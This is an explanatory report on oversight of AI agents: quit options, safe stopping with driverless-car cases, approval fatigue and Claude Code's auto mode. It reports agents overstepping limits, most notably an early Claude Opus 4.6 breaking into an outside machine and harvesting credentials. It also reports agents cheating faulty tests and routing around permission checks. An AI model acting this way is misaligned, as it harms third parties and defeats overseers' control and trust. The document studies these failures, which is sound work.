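A second experiment isolates the effect of a hook more cleanly. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) attached a single rule to the tool call itself, blocking any change to data until a verification step had succeeded. None of 467 such changes went through before verification, compared with 4.3% without the rule, and task success was about the same (49% with the rule, 46% without). Another design, which moved the agent through fixed phases with limited tools in each, still let 4.4% through before verification, and task success fell to 20%.

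A hook applies its rule whatever the model believes, whereas a model left to its own judgement may notice a problem and carry on, as Mythos 5 did in incident A. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found 25 cases out of 509 in which a model called a claim forged and, in the same response, carried out the action based on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back after spotting a forgery, so this behaviour depends on the model.

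But the hook can only enforce rules someone has written. It would accept an invented reason for Sarah's bonus as readily as a real one, and might miss that the manager's message reads like a joke. A model could catch both. Writing the rules also takes work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think that a small team could write them fairly quickly for a fixed set of payroll tools, but that hundreds of varied tools would need domain experts and people with authority over policy.

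Hooks are therefore a natural way to enforce fixed approval rules, while the model's judgement covers other cases. Microsoft's Agent Framework already lets an agent pass a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a set level.

### Why the agent needs a way out

Sometimes no answer or approval can make a task possible, so the agent needs to be able to end it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this option on 12 models in 144 risky scenarios with missing details. The agents were either told nothing about quitting, told that they could quit at any time, or told that they must quit in certain situations, such as when they could not rule out harm from any available action.

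In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With no quit option, the agent picks the first. With the simple notice, it recognises the ambiguity but reasons that it must finish the task to be helpful, so it sends the Bitcoin. With the specified instruction, it stops and asks which address to use.

Another language model scored each run's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table lists the scores for no option, simple notice and specified instruction, in that order, with quit rates for the last two.

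| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Quit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 / 1.47 / 2.23 | 1.06 / 1.08 / 1.05 | 34% / 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 / 1.28 / 1.87 | 1.18 / 1.03 / 0.87 | 30% / 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 / 1.77 / 2.13 | 1.98 / 1.88 / 1.92 | 1% / 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 / 0.95 / 1.15 | 1.07 / 1.03 / 1.13 | 6% / 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 / 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.92 / 0.83 | 1% / 1% |
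| *Average of all 12* | *0.79 / 0.96 / 1.19* | *1.01 / 1.01 / 0.98* | *11% / 25%* |

The specified instruction raised safety by 0.39 points on average, more than twice the gain from the simple notice. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points, while most of the open-weight models rarely quit and improved little. Without a quit option, GPT-5 was much safer than the other models, so quitting is only one way for an agent to stay safe.

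The instruction probably reduces helpfulness by more than the measured 0.03 points. The grader could award two of the three helpfulness points to an agent that correctly quit an ambiguous, high-stakes task, which explains how Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of tasks and score almost the same. The study also included no clear, safe tasks, so it could not show how often the instruction would make agents quit tasks they should finish.

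Giving agents a way to stop also reduces cheating on tasks they cannot complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents could flag the task for a person and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

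Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a tool for reporting faults and a written ban on cheating, separately and together. Eight models worked on nine coding problems with faulty tests. They cheated in 23.6% of runs with neither measure, 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with the ban and 5.3% with both. They solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither. The tool came with advice that reporting was always better than cheating, so the 15.0% figure does not isolate the effect of the tool itself. The models could always have mentioned a fault in their final answer, but seldom did, even when they had noticed it.

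In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort a task during another security exercise with an accidental internet connection (incident D in Anthropic's September assessment). The model gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off the target and made the task impossible. It recognised this and used a command to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

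While the run continued, the model looked for permitted ways to reach the target and found none. It then explored its surroundings, reached the internet and got into an outside party's machine. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended only when it used up its computing allowance.

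The broken exit was only one cause. The model also described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps and never questioned whether it had permission to attack them. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the other three, and considers it less worrying, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

In reruns of incident C, the model quit promptly once it had permission, which suggests that a working exit could have changed the outcome. When Anthropic started the reruns from a later point in the incident, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit may therefore be most useful as soon as the agent discovers that it cannot complete the task. Developers should test the exit as they would any other safety control, and a failed attempt to quit should block further tool calls and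 alert a person.

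## Stopping without causing harm

An agent with a working exit can still stop at a bad moment, as the flight agent would if it stopped just after cancelling the booking. A safe stop leaves the surroundings, or a half-finished task, in an acceptable state. The best evidence on how hard it is to stop safely comes from driverless cars, which take up part of the road wherever they stop.

### The minimal risk condition

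When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, engineers want it to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over and bring the car to that condition. At Level 4, the system must do so itself. The standard permits anything from halting in the current lane to driving back to a depot.

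Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), considers this too lenient. Smith distinguishes the stop a system can achieve in its present state from the stop people should expect, given the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both tests. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the system can do, because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. But the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder, so Smith counts this stop as a failure of the system. Without that distinction, a car that can only stop in its lane would meet the standard by definition.

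The definition also covers only the risk of a crash. A stopped car with its hazard lights flashing may be unlikely to hit anything but can still block an ambulance. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, uses almost the same wording as the SAE standard.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo (2026) reported this figure to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service.

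Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The staff advise the car but do not steer it, and the car normally waits only briefly for their reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from three days after the blackout, reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited.

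The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, the utility's start time from Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the city's records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
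| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of problem cars to the city reach their peak |

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The figure of 1,593 overstates the problem at dark traffic signals, because it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic and other drivers. It also does not show how far past two minutes each stop lasted, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

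The effect on emergency services is also disputed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo's filing mentions two cases in which emergency crews moved a car themselves, while the city found at least four. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its staff did not keep these records to study driverless cars, and that the records cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

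Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo instead attributed the delays to the number of requests. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and thought that Waymo should have suspended its service sooner. The timeline supports Koopman, since almost an hour passed between the spike in requests and the suspension. But after a suspension, each car still has to find somewhere to park or cross more dark junctions on its way to a depot, which may be why reports peaked after 6 pm.

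### Why the requests arrived together

Invented numbers show how quickly such a backlog builds. Suppose that remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 a minute arrive for unrelated reasons, so the staff hardly ever fall behind. A blackout then raises arrivals to 60 a minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 30 minutes 600 requests are waiting. At 40 a minute, the staff need 15 minutes to clear them, so a car that asks now will wait 15 minutes. In general, if $a$ requests arrive and staff clear $s$ requests each minute, and $a$ is larger than $s$, the wait after $t$ minutes is

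$$\frac{(a-s)\,t}{s}$$

The delay also outlasts its cause. If arrivals fall to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear. Having the cars ask a third less often from the start would have prevented most of the delay, because 40 requests a minute would have arrived and the staff could have roughly kept pace.

Staffing for the average number of requests works when cars need help independently of one another, because their requests usually come at different times. In a blackout, every car meets the same problem, so the requests arrive together. A blackout also leaves fewer people free to help the cars. On the day of the San Francisco outage, emergency operators received about 40% more calls than usual and the fire department received 58% more, while its crews were also moving stalled cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts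 Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Koopman's warning that an earthquake would have been a far more serious test.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Each check was reasonable for a single car, but it was a mistake to judge the policy one car at a time, because the harm from a request depended on how many other cars were requesting confirmation too.

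Extra staff might not have solved the problem. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that companies may handle queues badly, so that delays grow more than the staff shortage would explain. Images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival could waste effort clearing a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting for its turn. Smith suggests that staff may need to treat the cars as one system and free some before others.

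### What changed afterwards

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so cars there would have more context and ask less often. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. It would not disclose how many cars each remote worker covers.

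Marking a district resolves the same question for every car at once, which is useful when the cars are uncertain for the same reason. But a wrong answer also reaches every car, whereas separate confirmations would give staff a chance to notice an exception, such as a junction where police are directing traffic.

The fix is also limited to blackouts. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks display, and that others later stalled in traffic lanes. Crowds caused that jam, so the fix would not have helped. The president of the firefighters' union said robotaxis "turn into paperweights" when they are lined up behind one that does not know what to do.

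State regulators tightened the rules without publicly settling who was to blame for the blackout's traffic jams. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV began drafting these rules in 2024, so they are not simply a response to the blackout.

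Companies must now report immobilised cars too, and explain how their systems reach a minimal risk condition. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the DMV previously learned of such cars only from social media and the news, including those that activists disabled in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. But the new reports cover only cars in traffic lanes that someone has to retrieve or drive, regardless of how long they are stopped. By Waymo's count, over 96% of its long stops during the blackout would not meet that definition.

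In August, staff at the Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service over an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the blackout. Huneycutt (2026) explains in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* that the staff considered safe operation on the road to be the DMV's responsibility. They had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and found its reply "responsive", but they were judging the application, not what went wrong in December.

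Waymo's cars later made the opposite mistake. In November 2026, the DMV ordered them off California's freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled. Neither report links these faults to the changes made after the blackout, but the faults show why making cars stop less often is a poor remedy for stopping too much.

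### Two crashes with opposite errors

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm commissioned to analyze the crash, concluded that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over.

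Pulling over is usually the better way to stop, and Smith's proposal would generally require it. In this case it made the injuries worse because the car did not recognise that someone was underneath it. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a safe state but was itself risky, and the software chose it using the same faulty assessment of the situation that made a safe stop necessary.

The Uber crash of 18 March 2018 involved a pause at the wrong time. A test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but a built-in delay then suppressed hard braking for one second.

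Uber had added this one-second delay to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. It gave the system time to verify the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the driver had been looking at a phone. Braking hard during that second might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the car's speed. Checking before acting is sensible only if it is safe to wait, and waiting was dangerous here because the car was travelling towards a person at about 40 miles an hour.

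### Half-finished tasks in software

A software agent can usually stop more safely than a car, but stopping partway through a task can leave other people's work in disorder. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. If it moves them one at a time and stops after 400, neither database has a complete list. If it copies all the records, checks the copy and deletes the originals last, it can stop at any point before the deletion and leave the old list intact. Similarly, the flight agent should reserve the new seat before giving up the old one, if the airline allows it.

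A developer can plan for interruptions by asking, for each step, what would be left if the agent stopped immediately afterwards. Questions and approval prompts belong before the first step after which stopping would cause harm. Once the agent has passed that point, finishing may be safer than stopping, unless there is new doubt about whether the task should be done at all.

Databases offer a stronger safeguard called a transaction, which applies a group of changes together or not at all. The agent can prepare the changes, check the result and only then commit them. If it stops before committing, the database discards the changes. This works well within one database, but an agent usually cannot combine an airline's booking and a hotel's into a single transaction.

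An open transaction can also lock the records it involves. If an agent waits an hour for approval with the payroll records locked, nobody else can use them during that time. The agent should release the records while it waits and recheck the facts before acting, as with Sarah's bonus.

When a task spans several systems, the agent needs a way to reverse each completed step, such as cancelling the hotel if the flight booking fails. Reversals are often incomplete, since a refund may not include the booking fee and a second email cannot make someone forget the first. Reversing a step can also do new damage, much as pulling over did in the Cruise case. If an agent restores yesterday's copy of a database to undo its own mistake, it also erases every customer order placed since that copy was made. An agent that is unsure what went wrong should therefore check what its undo would change, and may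 do better to stop its own work and report the state of each step.

The agent also needs a plan for when nobody replies. If it has not started the task, the safe default is usually to do nothing and let the request expire. If it has already cancelled the flight, a refundable reservation on the next one may be a better default. Silence should never count as approval for a severe or irreversible action. An agent can also give the user more time to reply by extending a reservation, much as Electric Elves postponed meetings. It should tell the user when the reservation will run out and what will happen then.

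Companies that run thousands of agents could face a problem like the one in the blackout. If a payment service starts returning unclear replies, every agent that uses it may ask for help within minutes. The software could group identical questions so that one person can answer them together, and prioritize tasks that are causing harm while they wait. It could also stop launching new tasks as soon as requests for help rise sharply, like suspending the taxi service early.

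Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials to take part. Developers of software agents can run a much cheaper drill by halting an agent after each step of a practice task, leaving its questions unanswered and inspecting what it leaves behind. They can then repeat the test with many agents asking questions at once.

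## The people who answer the questions

A drill in which nobody answers an agent's questions can show what the agent leaves behind, but it doesn't test how well people answer. An approval prompt protects the user only if the person reading it would refuse a dangerous action. Approval fatigue makes refusal less likely, and it is hard to measure in ordinary use because most prompts concern harmless commands and an approval looks the same whether or not the person thought about it.

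### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

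The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

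Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, not from the same people as they tired. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

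Anthropic sells Claude Code, the coding agent that includes auto mode, and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own code. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the command they were supposed to catch was meant to be obvious. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch at work. Even if the testers had caught three times as many of these commands, their share would have been about 41%, less than half of auto mode's.

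### What users do with prompts at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts if one command in 1,000 were dangerous.

Many users avoid prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which means it could do almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

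Independent evidence supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

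Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. This adjustment matters because frequent users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so its percentages may not apply to developers in general.

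Sometimes the prompt gives the user too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Even an alert user could not judge that request without opening the script.

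*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. It also cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An agent that stops asking about an action because its user has always approved it may therefore be learning from approvals the user gave without thinking.

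### Asking fewer and larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully than permission requests.

The contrast may arise partly because plans have many steps. If users objected to each step as rarely as they reject a single command, about 3% of the time, a 16-step plan would contain at least one objectionable step 39% of the time, since $1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$. Users may also reject a plan to refine it. To find out whether people catch more dangers in plans, someone would have to hide a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands.

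Larger questions have advantages even if people pay no more attention to each step. One plan replaces 16 interruptions, and the user sees it before the agent has done work that a correction would waste. The question is also about what the user wants, which they know well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. When asked where agents should check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

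But a plan can't settle every detail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A user could easily approve a plan with that wording and be shocked by the result, so something still has to check individual commands.

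### Letting software approve routine actions

Auto mode lets an agent read and search files freely. It also allows edits inside the project's folder, on the assumption that the user can review them later through version control. A second model examines most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and reasons about it only if the decision is to block. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but, like the guard in the bonus example, not the agent's explanations.

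When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running with no user present, it ends the run instead.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode on individual and team plans. Users can still choose manual approval, and the company recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

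In early tests, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so adding the second stage greatly reduced interruptions but let more overstepping through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

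Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested that weakness in April with 128 requests whose aim was clear but whose scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because it does not examine edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. When the usual tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing files. Of the actions it did examine, auto mode missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

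Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, partly by giving the reviewing model more information about the code it protects, so these rates may be out of date. They also come from deliberately difficult cases and include no comparison with people. Even so, they show how much the 89% figure depends on the commands being clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode from May and June 2026. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

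Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety software had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, so these percentages do not describe ordinary sessions. If the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would affect about 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making the auto mode rate higher. The real flagging rates could just as easily widen the gap in auto mode's favor. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the tasks they gave the agent. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but cannot establish that it is.

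### Arguments over taking people out of routine approvals

The best argument for automated approval is that many users would otherwise have no check at all. A careful reviewer may lose some protection by switching to auto mode, as Anthropic concedes, but a user who has turned prompts off gains a lot. Supervision is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

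An automated check could also give people more reason to read the prompts that remain. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check flags 83% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's early tests. Out of 100,000 commands, it would flag 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged commands would find a dangerous one about every six prompts, instead of every thousand.

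When auto mode flags a command, it gives the agent a chance to find another route before asking a person. This saves the user's time when the new route is safe, but it also gives a persistent agent several attempts. If the check missed 17% of dangerous attempts and the attempts were independent, an agent that made three would get at least one through 43% of the time. The true figure may be much lower, because real attempts would probably resemble one another and Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still do more than the task required.

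Other critics doubt that a model can stand in for the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that some approvals depend on facts that only the user has and no model can supply, however capable. The paper also warns that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the model that checks it. Auto mode partly addresses this by not showing the reviewing model what the agent has read.

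The paper's survey of 21 agent products, current to April 2026, found that most asked people to approve actions and none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. The paper presents this as evidence that developers had learned from experience to keep people involved. Auto mode, which Ji and colleagues tested that same month, weakens the argument because it does much of what the paper reported no product doing.

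However, the paper's proposals are compatible with automated approval. It recommends that software let low-risk actions through, ask people about high-risk ones, and settle ambiguities before work begins. It also recommends permissions that can be narrowed. Each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and few products help users reverse this. The paper compares approval prompts to browser security warnings, which most people once ignored. Researchers improved them by simplifying the wording, showing fewer warnings and making the safe choice automatic.

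The programmer Simon Willison also thinks auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. That would limit the damage from a wrong approval, whether it came from a person or an automated check. The evidence supports using both a person and an automated check for the short list of severe actions that already justify a fixed approval rule. People in the tester study approved most of the commands that auto mode blocked, so a person's approval should not override the check too easily.

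### How people decide after a machine defers

When auto mode falls back to asking the user, the user learns that the software has had trouble with the task. Models of learning to defer usually assume that people decide a case equally well whether or not they know a machine passed it to them, but experiments have found that this knowledge can change their decisions.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had been too unsure to classify any of the photographs. With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When a message said that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a hard case and concentrated more.

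Showing the AI's tentative answer made people less accurate overall. On images the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell to 41.9% when they saw its answer without being told that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues doubted that these results would hold for other tasks or for people with different expertise.

A later medical study found that a deferral message can cause harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which all required different treatments. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place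 of the wrong ones.

The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the deferral more realistic. The table covers only the conditions for which they hid a prediction or would have hidden one.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
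| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions.

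Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory, partly because the experienced group also included more physicians. An agent that hands over a partly finished case should probably list each undecided matter as an open question, because people may take a deferral alone as reassurance.

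Handing over fewer cases to people can work well when the AI reliably identifies the easy ones. The Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, summarises a trial in which 31,301 women had routine mammograms. In one arm, AI cleared the low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. For comparison, radiologists also read all the scans in the standard way. The AI approach reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the approach also found about 15% more cancers and called back nearly 15% more women for further tests. The extra detections may be due more to the AI support than to the radiologists having fewer scans to read, since the trial changed both at once.

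A hand-off during a conversation can also help, if the system detects its own uncertainty. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviews a trial with 2,185 outpatients, in which an audio chatbot answered questions and called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty. Patients who used the chatbot were more satisfied than those who spoke only to nurses (3.91 against 3.39 on average), and they had to repeat questions less often. Ratings of accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. The same nurses rotated between the two groups, and the analysis does not seem to have accounted for differences between nurses or shifts. A later check found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers from the chatbot. The chatbot had flagged 34 of these, so nurses were not prompted to review the other six.

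## Training models to ask at the right time

Most of the pauses described so far come from software around the model or from instructions in its prompt. Developers can also train the model to ask, which might help in situations that no rule covers. But much of the existing training and testing of models rewards guessing.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that scoring a wrong answer the same as "I don't know" helps explain why language models make things up. Suppose a 100-question test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model knows 60 of the answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and an average of 70 if it guesses. A guess can never lower its score, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is.

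Now suppose that each wrong answer loses $k$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which beats "I don't know" only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and guessing would lower its average score from 60 to 40. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than 90% sure would set the penalty at nine points.

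If asking a question deducts $c$ points and always gets a correct reply, the model should answer without asking only when $p > 1 - c/(1+k)$. This is the earlier rule for weighing a question against a mistake, where a mistake loses $1+k$ points relative to a correct answer. Even with no penalty for errors, a model that loses a tenth of a point for asking should ask when its confidence is below 90%. This only works if the test includes someone to reply, because otherwise a question uses up a turn and earns nothing.

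Several well-known agent tests fail to reward checking or can even penalize it, according to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. AgentBench checks only the final state of a database, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that looked it up. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent that checks its work may run out of them. Scoring only the end result can also reward inaction. On τ-bench, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

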